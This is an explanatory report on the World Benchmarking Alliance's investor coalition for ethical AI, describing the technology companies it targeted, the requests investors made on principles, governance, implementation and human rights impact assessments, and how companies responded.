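# The World Benchmarking Alliance's investor coalition on ethical AI: which companies it targeted and what it asked of them

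## What is the coalition, and which companies did it target?

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI is a group of institutional investors and civil society organisations that presses large technology companies to publish and follow rules for their use of artificial intelligence. The World Benchmarking Alliance, an Amsterdam-based non-profit, launched it in September 2022 as the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion. The Alliance mainly scores big companies on their contribution to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and publishes the scores for free.

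One of the World Benchmarking Alliance's scorecards, the Digital Inclusion Benchmark ("the benchmark"), rates technology companies on access to digital technology, digital skills, safe use and innovation. It covered 100 companies in 2020, 150 in 2021 and 200 from 2023 on. Researchers use what each company has made public, and companies can respond to a draft. AI ethics was at first a small part of the benchmark. The Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) explains that the 2023 edition covered it with four questions about ethical frameworks and committees, within an indicator on research and development.

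The coalition uses investor engagement. Shareholders, or the asset managers who hold shares on their behalf, write to a company, call it and meet its staff to try to change its policies or disclosures. The company can ignore them, but it then risks stronger steps such as a shareholder resolution.

The asset managers Fidelity International and Boston Common Asset Management have led the investors from the start. Candriam joined them in the second phase, which began in 2024, and Amundi, the largest asset manager in Europe, followed in 2025. A smaller civil society arm, led by Women at the Table and later also by Paradigm Initiative, works mainly on public events and policy submissions.

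Reports differ on how many investors took part at the launch. The World Benchmarking Alliance's 2023 report gives 33 at the launch and 34 a year later, but the table below those figures has 32 names. Its second report, *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), gives 32 at the launch, with USD 6.9 trillion under management. By November 2025 there were 64 investors with USD 11.3 trillion, although a footnote marks one, the Church of England Pensions Board, as a former member. These totals cover everything the investors manage, including assets other than technology shares. Under the Alliance's *Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI Investor Engagement Workstream Terms of Reference* (2024), each investor speaks in meetings only for the assets it manages, not for the combined total.

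### The first list: 44 companies

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2022), which sets out the first members' aims, reports that only 20 of the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark disclosed a commitment to ethical AI principles. Such a commitment is a public statement of the rules a company follows when it develops, uses or buys AI. The coalition drew its targets from the other 130 companies. The Alliance wrote to all of them, and investors then approached 44, concentrating on those with no public principles.

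In ESG Investor's *Tech Giants Under Pressure to Commit to Ethical AI*, Lourdes Montenegro, who then led the Alliance's digital work, explained why the coalition started by asking for published principles. She said more specific demands about usage and disclosure would complicate matters too early, and that "we first need to get everyone in the door". This is sensible, because a published statement is easy to check, takes a company little effort, and gives investors a text to which they can later hold it. But the test picks out companies that have disclosed nothing, and these aren't necessarily the companies whose AI can do the most harm. ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, failed the test because it had still published no core AI principles at the end of 2025, whereas the Alliance accepted Meta's 2021 blog post on five "pillars" of responsible AI.

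In later documents, the Alliance puts the number of companies with public principles in the same 2021 edition at 33 rather than 20, and it does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the 20 are companies that expressly committed to their principles, while the 33 include every company that had published some. The Alliance made the same distinction in 2023, when it found that only 24 of the 52 companies with a public framework had a clearly stated commitment. If this explanation is right, about 13 companies in the pool of 130 already had principles of some kind.

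This also leaves it slightly unclear whether all 44 companies lacked public principles. Investors wrote in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) that the 44 did not yet have them. The 2023 report is less definite, describing outreach to 44 of the 150 companies, "focusing on" those without principles. A list of the 44 would settle the question, but there is none in the two progress reports, the 2024 statement or the terms of reference. The public record gives only the companies' broad locations (the United States, Europe and Asia, including China) and a handful of names that the 2023 report mentions as examples.

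The Alliance named companies in an annex to its 2025 report, and says the annex covers every company that investors tried to engage. The annex is little help in identifying the companies on the first list, because it doesn't show when each company was added. It may also be incomplete. According to the 2023 report, investors had contacted all 19 companies that newly published principles in the coalition's first year. Those 19 should include six companies whose principles date from 2022 (Cisco, Dell, Naspers, Panasonic, Xiaomi and Yandex), but none of the six is in the annex. Either investors contacted more companies than the annex lists, or the 2023 report overstated their outreach.

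### How investors' holdings shaped the choice

Investors chose largely from companies they already owned. At the launch, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2022) announced that members would approach relevant technology companies "in their respective portfolios". Under the terms of reference, an investor who signs the coalition's statement can name the companies it wants to talk to and say whether it would rather lead the dialogue or assist. A steering committee, made up of the Alliance and the lead investors, then assigns companies case by case, allowing five to seven investors for each. If several want to lead, the committee considers how much each has invested in the company, how much contact each has already had with it, and whether each has the staff to lead.

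These detailed rules date from January 2024, but according to the same document, the first phase also had "a structured allocation process" that took investors' preferences into account.

So a company with poor disclosure could stay off the list if none of the thirty-odd members was an interested shareholder, while a widely held company had several chances to get onto it. The Alliance doesn't describe choosing companies at random or ranking the 130 by risk. This could skew comparisons between the 44 and the rest of the benchmark, since the 44 probably had more attentive shareholders to begin with.

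Practical limits also affected which companies were targeted. The terms of reference warn new investors that dialogues already exist with at least 40 companies, so they may not get the ones they ask for. An investor who joined in 2024 and wanted a company that already had a full team would have had to pick another, and this alone added companies to the list.

### The second list: 81 companies

In February 2024 the coalition began its second phase and asked companies for evidence of governance, implementation and human rights impact assessments as well as principles. Investors pledged in the World Benchmarking Alliance's new statement to extend their efforts to all 200 companies in the benchmark, but in practice the number of targets grew from 44 to 81.

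The change came partly from a merger. Candriam had been running a separate initiative on facial recognition. ESG Investor reported in 2022 that it was working with 20 other investors on bias, accuracy, privacy and misuse. This group, whose members had already tried to talk to sellers of the technology, joined the coalition for its second phase. Investors could now focus on a company because it sold a particular product, as well as because it lacked a document.

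The annex shows how far the list spread. The World Benchmarking Alliance sorts the companies roughly as follows.

| Group | Number of companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom operators | 20 | Verizon, Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom, Bharti Airtel, América Móvil, MTN |
| Chip makers and other hardware firms | 20 | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, ASML, Samsung, Apple, Lenovo |
| Software and platform firms | 17 | Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent |
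| Neighbouring industries, such as retail, streaming, travel and ride-hailing | about 20 | eBay, JD.com, Netflix, Spotify, Airbnb, Uber, Grab, DiDi |

The boundaries between the groups are loose. The Alliance puts Rogers, a Canadian telecom operator, with Netflix and Spotify under entertainment and streaming, and it treats Nintendo as a hardware firm because its consoles run on other companies' chips. Many companies in the last group build AI into consumer products but don't regard themselves as AI companies.

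The annex lists about 31 American companies, 22 Asian and 17 European, though it doesn't give headquarters, so these counts come from sorting the companies by home country. Nine of the Asian companies are Chinese, including Baidu, Meituan and Pinduoduo. Canada, Latin America and Australasia have two companies each, and Africa has one, the telecom operator MTN. The tilt towards the United States is unsurprising, since the benchmark covers the largest technology companies and the coalition's members are mostly European and North American asset managers.

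### Leaders as well as laggards

The list also came to include companies with ethical AI principles, not only those without them. In September 2023 the Alliance published a table of the 52 benchmarked companies that had such principles. Thirty of them, including Microsoft, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, appear in the 2025 annex.

The overlap alone is weak evidence, because a company might have had no principles in 2022, published them under pressure and stayed on the list. The dates in the 2023 table are stronger evidence, because they show that 19 of the 30 companies adopted their principles in 2021 or earlier, before the coalition existed. Microsoft adopted its principles in 2016; SAP, Alphabet and Deutsche Telekom in 2018; and Samsung, Orange and Vodafone in 2019. If the 2024 statement describes the 44 correctly, all 19 must have joined the list in the second phase. The other 11, such as Nokia,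 Palantir, Verizon and Spark New Zealand, have principles from 2022 or 2023 and may well have been on the first list.

Some of the newcomers were among the benchmark's top performers. Only Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft and Telefónica got full marks on the Alliance's trial AI indicator in 2023, and two of the three are in the annex. The annex also includes TSMC, Broadcom and SK Hynix, which, like ASML, had not yet published their core principles when the Alliance wrote its 2025 report.

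The coalition also targeted companies that already had ethical AI principles, which was what it had first asked for, mostly because the Alliance had found that having principles guaranteed little. By the Alliance's count, 52 companies had principles, but only eight of them explained how they put them into practice, and six showed that they considered AI in human rights impact assessments. A company could therefore meet the first request and still disclose almost nothing about what it did. Once investors began to ask about practice, nearly every company in the benchmark had shortcomings to explain, and the distinction between the 130 and the 20 became much less useful.

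Jan Rydzak, who had taken over the Alliance's digital work, gave another reason in ESG Investor's *WBA Sharpens Ethical AI Focus*. He hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company that disclosed more than its peers would become the reference point for the rest. The coalition therefore needs good companies on its list, since a dialogue with Microsoft or SAP can produce an example for investors to show other companies. Emilie Goodall of Fidelity International had already said in the 2023 report that the coalition wanted progress from the supposed leaders as well as the laggards.

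Timing also made the large cloud and platform companies hard to leave out, regardless of what they had published in 2018. ChatGPT came out soon after the coalition's launch, and companies rushed to build generative AI into their products or announce their own. In the 2024 statement, investors argued that both the risks and the opportunities had arrived exceptionally fast, and that high-level principles were no longer enough to address them.

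Widening the list of targeted companies made the coalition's results harder to judge. The companies on the first list had no ethical AI principles, so investors could check whether each one had published some. That test doesn't work for the 19 companies that had principles before the coalition began, so investors have to look for other evidence, such as a board committee with real authority or a published impact assessment.

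### How many targets were there?

The sources differ on the size of both lists. The usual figure for the first phase is 44 companies, but one passage of the 2023 report says investors engaged 41. For the second phase, the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2025 report gives 81 as the number of companies targeted, but it counts 76 when reporting results, and its annex has 77 rows. PRI (2025), an investor network, gives 80 in the award text it published when it gave the coalition its human rights prize.

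Investors probably approached 77 companies. The totals line in the annex adds up to that number, as do the 52 companies that responded and the 25 that, according to the report's conclusion, never did. The difference between 76 and 77 looks like a mistake and changes no percentage by more than about a point. The figure of 81 is harder to explain. Investors may have selected 81 companies and not approached four of them, but the Alliance does not say so, nor does it name the four companies missing from the published results.

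### Who falls outside

Even at its widest, the coalition targets only companies in the benchmark, and more than 120 of those 200 companies do not appear in the annex. Telefónica, IBM and Adobe, which all have long-standing AI principles, are absent. So is Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer of AI hardware, although the Alliance notes that it is one of the world's five largest technology companies by revenue.

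The benchmark covers technology companies, so the coalition also leaves out banks, hospitals and police forces. The investors' statements nevertheless list finance, health and law enforcement among the fields where AI is spreading fastest. Lauren Compere of Boston Common told ESG Investor in 2022 that the questions apply to "any company with an interface", but the coalition has kept to technology and related sectors.

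The most important omissions from the list are private AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is missing even though the Alliance began its 2023 case for AI principles with complaints that regulators and civil society groups had made against the company. Most of the coalition's influence comes from owning listed shares, and neither company had any in the years the annex covers. The investors therefore could not vote at either company, attend an annual meeting or call an investor relations office. They could influence the development of the most advanced models only at listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta. The Alliance acknowledges in its 2025 report that AI startups are outside these investors' "direct sphere of influence". It suggests only that investors in listed companies share what they have learned with other campaigns that focus on startups.

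## What did investors ask companies to do?

In the statement that the World Benchmarking Alliance published in July 2022, investors asked companies, "as a first step", to disclose a commitment to principles for developing and applying AI ethically. They wanted the disclosure as a sign that senior management took the subject seriously. They did not list required principles, set a deadline or ask for evidence that companies followed their principles. They also encouraged companies to adopt policies and mechanisms guided by respect for human rights, but did not specify which ones.

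Their conversations with companies went further. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2023 report, investors worked from four questions:

1. How does the company define AI, and what part does AI play in its business and strategy?
2. How does it take ethics into account when it develops and deploys AI?
3. How does it govern the ethics of AI, and who is responsible for oversight?
4. Is it considering a public commitment to ethical AI principles, or already preparing one?

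Only the last question was about the document that investors had formally requested. The others already dealt with governance and practice.

Having principles did not guarantee responsible practice, and the first dialogues suggested that companies without them could still be working on responsible AI. Spotify had no consolidated public principles and kept its internal guidelines private, but it had published a large body of research on responsible AI, including lessons from an assessment of its own algorithms. Companies could often name a board committee, but investors rarely learned which managers wrote the policies or how staff could take a concern to the board.

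Investors also needed a common list of requests. Jan Rydzak of the Alliance told ESG Investor that, with regulation so uncertain, many of them were "not quite sure what to ask of companies".

### The four requests of 2024

In the February 2024 statement on the World Benchmarking Alliance's website, investors asked companies to "implement, demonstrate, and publicly disclose" four things:

1. **Principles:** ethical rules for how the company develops, deploys or buys AI.
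2. **Governance:** strong oversight of AI from development through to use.
3. **Implementation:** specific tools and programmes that put the principles into practice, including in individual products and services.
4. **Impact assessment:** studies of the effects of AI, with an emphasis on human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) and on high-risk uses.

Investors asked for disclosure as well as action, so a company that works carefully but doesn't publish what it does fails to meet these requests. The World Benchmarking Alliance has since listed a 2026 investor statement, but the 2024 statement set the terms of the second phase.

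For their 2024 and 2025 meetings, investors then used a longer list of metrics, which the World Benchmarking Alliance published in its 2025 report. The Alliance called the list flexible and more relevant to some companies than to others, so the metrics are better read as a description of a good answer than as a minimum standard.

### Principles, and the argument over materiality

Under the metrics, a good set of principles is public, suits the company's business and contains a strong commitment. It covers topics such as accountability, transparency, human intervention and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a result). It also links to an account of how the company puts the principles into practice.

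The 2026 benchmark requires a company's AI principles to mention human rights or draw on international human rights standards, according to the research guidance on WikiRate, an open platform for data about companies. Researchers do not accept references to human well-being, values or agency instead.

Several companies objected that AI was not material to their business, or didn't apply to it at all. In the usual financial sense, an issue is material if it could affect a company's results enough to matter to shareholders. The World Benchmarking Alliance reported that this objection was especially common among media and communications firms that build equipment for internet and television access. It replied that such firms use AI widely, in recommendation systems, voice control, smart home products and chatbots, and that some advertise this on their websites. This is a good answer to firms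 that say AI doesn't apply to them, but it doesn't show that AI is material, since a firm can run a chatbot without its profits depending on it.

The Alliance's other reply was to appeal to double materiality, the idea that a company should report on its effects on people, the economy and the environment as well as on what affects its finances. On this view, a company can't ignore a harmful AI system just because the harm costs it nothing. But the Alliance concedes that there is no universally accepted definition of a material issue, and a company that uses the financial definition has little reason to be persuaded. Investors could have answered such a company with evidence that poor AI governance loses companies money. They warned of lost revenue and reputation in both statements but gave no figures or cases.

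Even so, the objection has become harder to sustain. *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, the World Benchmarking Alliance's article on the 2026 benchmark results, reported that far more companies acknowledged AI as a material risk than in 2023.

Other companies, particularly in the chip industry, argued that they didn't need a public commitment because they made only limited use of AI in their own operations. The World Benchmarking Alliance pointed out that Nvidia and Qualcomm, in the same industry, had detailed policies. Nvidia's chips are central to the AI business, so the company is a weak comparison for a firm that uses AI to calibrate machinery. For equipment makers, most of the risks the Alliance describes are commercial, such as faulty output or leaked process data.

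Writing principles for ethical AI takes little work. A company with few uses of AI can say so in a page and set rules for any uses that affect people, such as screening job applicants. It would be unreasonable to expect the same company to commission a series of outside assessments.

### Governance

The governance metrics are more demanding. Investors looked for board-level responsibility and training, and clear lines of responsibility to top executives. They wanted an oversight body of internal and external experts from varied backgrounds, with the power to veto, change or improve new and existing products. They also wanted the company to disclose this body's work, including cases and decisions.

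The power of veto is probably the most important of these, because a product team under pressure to launch can ignore a committee that only gives advice. This power is also hard to check from outside. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) acknowledged that more research was needed to tell effective structures from those that exist only on paper. The Alliance's 2026 test is somewhat more thorough. Its *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* reports that few companies say who oversees AI risks, how they apply their principles from development to use, or how they involve outside stakeholders.

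SAP, the German business software company, comes close to what investors described. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, SAP's executive board is accountable for the effects of AI, with support from a steering committee and an outside advisory panel. Its AI policy covers systems from partners and other suppliers as well as its own. Every AI project goes through a mandatory ethics assessment, and SAP bans certain "red line" uses, such as those that threaten personal freedom. It has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years and declines projects that fail the assessment. The Alliance doesn't report how many it has declined, so it's difficult to tell how often the review changes anything.

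### Implementation

On implementation, investors asked about risk management and adversarial testing. They wanted each business unit and the group as a whole to include AI risks in their ordinary risk systems, from an AI system's design through to its use. They favoured the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. They also asked companies to consider ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

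Investors expected evidence of effective adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which a team deliberately tries to get past a system's safeguards. They wanted companies to use their own experts, and outside consultants if possible, and to work with universities, governments and other companies on shared test data and methods. Investors also asked platform companies about harm to children, operations in conflict zones and whether users could opt out of data collection. Another question was who was responsible when a customer modified a model.

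The World Benchmarking Alliance uses Nokia, the Finnish network equipment maker, as an example of good practice. Nokia puts all its AI uses through several layers of screening and brings in a human rights expert when someone flags a risk. Screening starts at the research stage, so the company can catch doubtful experiments early, and Nokia logs and tracks every project. Staff take mandatory ethics training that includes a module on AI. This process could plausibly find problems before a product reaches customers, but the Alliance's description includes no rejected projects and no independent check, so it is better evidence that the process exists than that it works.

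AI that companies buy is harder to supervise than AI they build. The World Benchmarking Alliance cited a Deloitte estimate that 65% of companies buy packaged AI or subscribe to it as a service rather than building their own. Investors asked several companies how they judged the ethics of the AI firms they acquired, and whether commercial clients had to follow their AI guidelines. They found little evidence of consistent checks, and few companies thought they were responsible for monitoring how customers used their models. Buyers, at least, can do more. Spark New Zealand, a telecom operator, requires an assessment of a supplier's security, privacy and AI safety when its staff acquire a tool.

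### Human rights impact assessments

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) starts with the people a product may harm, rather than the risks to the company. It is usually based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Assessors first identify actual and possible harms. They then work out whether the company causes each harm, contributes to a harm that others cause, or is "directly linked" to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to remedy it, while one that is only linked to it should try to prevent or reduce it. Finally, the assessors recommend what to do.

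An AI-focused HRIA applies these steps to particular AI systems. For facial recognition sold to police, for example, assessors might ask which groups the system misidentifies most often, who could be wrongfully arrested as a result, and whether the seller could restrict its use.

Under the coalition's metrics, a company should conduct regular assessments that involve a range of stakeholders, use outside expertise where needed and lead to action on the risks. It should also publish a summary of each assessment's scope and recommendations, but it could do this without revealing what the assessors found.

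The 2026 benchmark's guidance, also on WikiRate, is more detailed. A company must disclose that it conducts human rights impact assessments on AI systems it has built or obtained from others, and general human rights checks don't count. It must describe what each assessment covers, who is or could be affected, and the risks to their rights. It should also show that it consults stakeholders and monitors the effects for as long as the system is in use. No company met this standard in 2026, although 16 had passed a looser test in 2024.

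#### The Microsoft assessment

The Alliance considers only one published assessment close to the 2026 standard. Microsoft commissioned it from the American law firm Foley Hoag, which published its findings as *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023). The firm studied cloud and AI products that Microsoft licensed to American police and immigration authorities, with particular attention to harm to Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. It reviewed company policies, spent three days at Microsoft's headquarters and consulted more than fifty people, including eleven senior executives.

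The assessors found no case in which Microsoft itself caused a human rights harm. In most cases, they argued, Microsoft supplied a general platform on which others built their own tools, which made it less responsible for discriminatory policing or surveillance. They thought it bore more responsibility where it had helped design the product. Microsoft had developed a system with the New York Police Department that combines camera feeds, licence plate readings and arrest records, and in that case they thought it had at least a duty to reduce harm. They recommended that Microsoft try to limit harmful uses even when it supplied only the platform, seek more outside advice on product design and state its human rights expectations in contracts.

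In June 2021, more than a year before the coalition launched, a Catholic religious order filed a shareholder resolution demanding this assessment, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. The shareholders withdrew the resolution once Microsoft agreed. The coalition therefore can't take credit for the best example of what it wants, which came from a kind of pressure investors usually reserve for when dialogue fails.

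Open MIC, a non-profit that had helped develop the resolution, was disappointed with the result. It objected that the assessors had ignored guidance from B-Tech, a UN human rights project on technology companies. Under that guidance, a company can contribute to a harm if its design, marketing or sales decisions make the harm more likely. It also matters whether the company knew of the risk, or should have known, and did nothing. Open MIC was not neutral, but its criticism is serious because a finding that Microsoft had contributed to harm would have given the company a duty to help remedy it.

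The assessment also excluded military customers and individual contracts, although the resolution had expressly called for coverage of military work. In August 2025 The Guardian alleged that an Israeli military unit had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft hired another law firm to investigate, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. The 2023 assessment could not have examined this use, because it did not cover military customers or agencies outside the United States. Readers could at least see those limits, which is a good reason to insist that companies publish the scope of such assessments.

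#### Are chip makers responsible for end uses?

One semiconductor company told investors that its role was limited to making chips efficient, fast and reliable for the companies that develop AI. This resembles Foley Hoag's argument about platforms, and it has some merit, because a firm that sells standard components through distributors may not know who uses its products or be able to stop harmful uses.

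The World Benchmarking Alliance replied that chip companies could set expectations for their buyers, perhaps through trade bodies, and noted that the Semiconductor Industry Association had published ethical guidelines on surveillance and policing in 2021. This is reasonable, but how much a company can do depends on what it sells and to whom. Foley Hoag quoted three factors from an earlier Microsoft report that could give a supplier more influence: how far it customises the product, how easily the customer could replace it, and whether the relationship continues after the sale. By these tests, a maker of scarce AI chips that also supplies software and support has much more influence than a maker of ordinary components. The objection is therefore a good reason to ask less of some chip makers, but not to excuse the whole industry.

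### How the benchmark scored these requests

In 2023 the World Benchmarking Alliance proposed a separate AI score for the benchmark, with eight questions worth 0.25 points each and a maximum of 2. Investors later drew on the same questions in their meetings. The table applies them to an invented company that meets every expectation except the ones on implementation and human rights impact assessments (HRIAs).

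| Question | Invented company | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have public AI principles for the whole group? | Yes | 0.25 |
| Does it clearly commit to them? | Yes | 0.25 |
| Are the principles its own? | Yes | 0.25 |
| Are they in a standalone document? | Yes | 0.25 |
| Do they include respect for human rights? | Yes | 0.25 |
| Does a committee oversee ethical AI? | Yes | 0.25 |
| Does it describe how it puts the principles into practice? | No | 0 |
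| Does it carry out AI-focused HRIAs? | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 out of 2** |

The company gets three-quarters of the points without showing that anyone follows its principles. Half of the points depend on whether the principles exist and how the company presents them, while it gets only 0.25 for a thorough programme of human rights impact assessments (HRIAs). The scheme could therefore make a company with good documents look better than its practices justify.

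The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) replaced the eight questions with five. They cover group-wide principles, a commitment to follow regional or international AI frameworks, respect for human rights, human rights impact assessments and governance. Companies no longer earn points for having a standalone document or writing their own principles. The invented company could be sure of meeting only the questions on principles and human rights. It has a committee, but it might fail on governance because it doesn't explain how it applies its principles.

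These changes lend some support to companies that complained that AI standards were immature. The 2023 proposal gave a company 0.25 points for writing its own principles, whereas the 2026 test rewards a commitment to external principles. In September 2024, seven months after investors had asked for HRIAs, the World Benchmarking Alliance called the lack of clear guidelines for conducting them on AI systems "a major obstacle".

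The coalition replied that immature standards should not stop companies from talking to investors in good faith. It also set up working groups to develop expectations for chip makers, telecom operators and platforms. Its argument about standards is persuasive for the simpler requests, since a company could learn from dozens of published principles and didn't need an international standard to make a director responsible for AI. The companies' objection was stronger for human rights impact assessments (HRIAs), and investors had good reason to accept imperfect first attempts.

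### What the requests leave out

The four requests mostly concern how a company makes decisions about AI, and none of them rules out a particular use. A company could meet all four and still sell facial recognition to the police or AI for autonomous weapons, provided it had assessed the risks and disclosed enough about them. Leaving out bans probably made it easier for dozens of investors with different policies to sign. Some investors separately press companies that sell facial recognition, and SAP has set its own bans on certain uses.

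The requests also barely address the safety of the most capable AI models. Investors asked for evidence of red teaming, but the metrics don't specify which dangers to test for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or what result should stop a release. They don't cover model theft or loss of human control either. *AI governance at a crossroads* (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2026) noted that many existing discussions already focused on technical safety and frontier models, and called for equal attention to accountability within companies. The limited attention to model safety makes sense for a telecom operator that uses AI to manage its network, but is less satisfactory for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop powerful models themselves.

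The World Benchmarking Alliance treats AI's environmental harm as outside the coalition's scope, although investors and chip companies increasingly agree that it matters. The metrics also do not cover how people harmed by an AI system can complain or get compensation.

Because the requests focus on disclosure, companies also get little credit for restraint in using AI. Nintendo, for example, has publicly taken a cautious approach. It avoids new generative AI tools in its game design, and its executives have pointed to the risks to privacy and intellectual property. But it has no standalone AI policy, and the Alliance found no notable AI disclosures from it.

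## How did investors approach companies, and how did companies respond?

Most of the coalition's work takes place in private. Storebrand Asset Management, a Norwegian fund manager and coalition member, prefers to approach technology companies jointly with other investors. It explained in *A human-centred architecture for AI* (2024) that the issues are broad and complex, and that the companies are so large that investors need to act together to have a reasonable chance of influencing them.

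### One engagement, step by step

An asset manager might sign the investor statement and ask to talk to a telecom operator in its portfolio. Under the World Benchmarking Alliance's January 2024 terms of reference, the steering committee then calls the investors to a first meeting two weeks after the signature deadline and forms teams of no more than seven members.

One investor in the operator's team becomes the lead engager and writes a short plan with objectives, milestones and questions. The supporting engagers comment on the plan, help to prepare and attend the meetings. The lead then contacts the operator's investor relations department, which deals with shareholders, explains the coalition's purpose and asks for a meeting. The terms of reference suggest five milestones:

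1. The team holds a first meeting and learns the company's position on ethical AI.
2. It puts clear requests to the company.
3. The company commits to act on them.
4. The team meets specialists, such as the chief information officer or sustainability staff, to assess implementation.
5. The company publicly commits to ethical AI principles.

The last milestone is effectively the goal of the first phase. None of the five milestones requires a company to publish a human rights impact assessment, although the same document asks companies for one. The milestones also include no step for a company that never replies.

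In its 2025 report, the World Benchmarking Alliance says that investor relations staff can help or hinder investors, either by introducing them to colleagues who know the subject or by keeping those colleagues out of reach. An investor who reaches those colleagues can learn details that rarely appear in a policy. The Alliance's case study of Telstra, the Australian telecom operator, includes such details. Telstra waited to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant until the underlying model was available in its region, and it consulted the government's Home Affairs department, which barred certain employees from using the tool.

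Lead engagers report on their progress at a quarterly meeting and send notes and a completed form to the steering committee. Members can also follow each company on a shared platform, according to PRI (2025). People outside the coalition had to wait until December 2025 for a progress report that the Alliance had expected to publish in late 2024. The previous report had come out more than two years earlier.

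### What members may say in public

Investors may not publicly attribute statements from a company meeting to anyone, including the company. The quarterly meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. An investor can announce that it leads the dialogue with a company but needs permission to name the others on the team.

Investors also may not speak for one another without written permission. In the terms of reference, the World Benchmarking Alliance says it limits the naming of other investors because each investor's relationship with a company is sensitive and individual. There is probably a legal reason too. Under US securities law, shareholders who act as a group and together own more than 5% of a company may have to disclose their holdings jointly, and the rules are stricter if they want to influence control. An investor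 who claimed to speak for all 64 members would make it easier to argue that they were such a group. In a disclaimer that PRI published with the coalition's award, the Alliance says that members make their own voting and investment decisions, and that it does not hold shares in order to influence control of a company. It also tells participants not to share commercially sensitive information.

The Alliance gives each team guidance and data on the company's performance but does not normally attend the meetings, so it learns what happened mainly from the investors' reports. Outsiders usually can't tell who met a company or how hard they pressed it.

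### Letters, working groups and the civil society arm

The World Benchmarking Alliance made the first approach, and began sending letters to the 130 companies in August 2022. By the coalition's launch in late September, the Alliance reported responses from just seven, or about 5%, though the companies had had only a few weeks to reply. The investors' follow-up had a much higher response rate, but they approached fewer companies, mostly ones whose shares they owned.

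In the second phase, the coalition added working groups for chip and hardware makers, telecom operators and platform companies. Companies in the same industry often give investors similar answers. The groups compare these answers, examine new disclosures and discuss whether a given standard suits the industry. Investors also learned from outside experts, including the digital rights group Access Now and researchers who had worked on the Ranking Digital Rights Index, a separate scorecard for technology companies. After the merger with Candriam's facial recognition initiative, investors prepared separate strategies for companies that sell that technology.

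Some companies had complained of "engagement fatigue", meaning too many similar requests from different campaigns. The coalition therefore gave observer status to four outside organisations, including the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. Observers can attend the quarterly meetings and contribute ideas, so that each campaign knows what the others are doing.

The civil society arm works separately. It published its own statement on responsible AI in September 2022, made a submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact and contributed to a policy brief for India's G20 presidency. In its 2025 report, the World Benchmarking Alliance recommends that investors and campaigners share more knowledge and pursue the same goals in parallel. But it advises against drawing shareholders into existing advocacy campaigns, because this can backfire where regulators are hostile to collective pressure.

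### How many companies replied?

In the first phase, 28 companies responded and 11 either didn't reply or declined to talk. The World Benchmarking Alliance's 2023 report gives the total number of companies as 44 in one place and 41 in another, so the response rate was either 64% or 68%. The report doesn't explain what happened with the other two or five companies.

The World Benchmarking Alliance reported that by the end of November 2025, 52 of 76 companies (68%) had responded and 31 had agreed to meet investors online. These totals go back to 2022, so a company that replied once and then stopped responding would still count. The response rate for the second phase alone looks lower. PRI's award text, from earlier in 2025, lists 37 replies to outreach letters and 26 active dialogues among 80 companies, or 46% and 33%. Some companies already in dialogue may not have needed a letter, so the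 two phases aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the figures suggest that the longer list included many companies that were harder to reach.

The Alliance also defines a response generously. In a footnote to the annex, it explains that responses range from "merely acknowledging outreach" to an active exchange of views. The annex therefore marks Alphabet and Amazon as responsive, as it does Microsoft, while the main text describes Alphabet and Amazon as avoiding dialogue. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) even lists them, with Apple and Meta, among the companies that "declined to participate". Presumably Alphabet and Amazon sent only a brief reply. Grab, the Singaporean ride-hailing company, is also marked as responsive in the annex but described as unresponsive or uninterested in the text.

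The number of meetings is a better measure of companies' willingness to talk, and by that measure about 41% were willing. Some of these dialogues may have been superficial, since the Alliance says certain companies kept their contact with investors "very limited or perfunctory".

### Which industries talked to investors?

The first three rows of the table use the World Benchmarking Alliance's own counts. The last row is a count from its annex of 13 consumer-facing companies in neighbouring industries.

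| Industry | Approached | Responded | Examples of companies that did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | 20 | 16 (80%) | Apple, Nvidia, AMD |
| Telecoms | 20 | 15 (75%) | Deutsche Telekom, Bharti Airtel, MTN |
| Software and platforms | 17 | 10 (59%) | Meta, Oracle, Snap |
| Retail, travel, streaming and ride-hailing | 13 | 3 (23%) | Netflix, Airbnb, JD.com |

Not all of these responses can have been meetings. The Alliance writes that 15 telecom operators "agreed to discuss" their AI practices, that investors brought 10 software companies "to the table", and that seven hardware companies met investors or accepted their invitations. That makes 32 companies in three industries, but the Alliance reports only 31 meetings across all industries. Some of the discussions were probably held by email.

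Hardware companies were the most willing to respond, even though several had argued that ethical AI hardly concerned them. ASML and TSMC both met investors, although neither had published AI principles. Deutsche Telekom did not respond, despite having earned full marks on the Alliance's trial AI indicator in 2023. A company's failure to respond is therefore not a reliable sign of how much it discloses. It may not reflect a general refusal to meet shareholders either, since some of the telecom operators in India, Mexico and South Africa that did not respond had talked to other investor groups about related topics.

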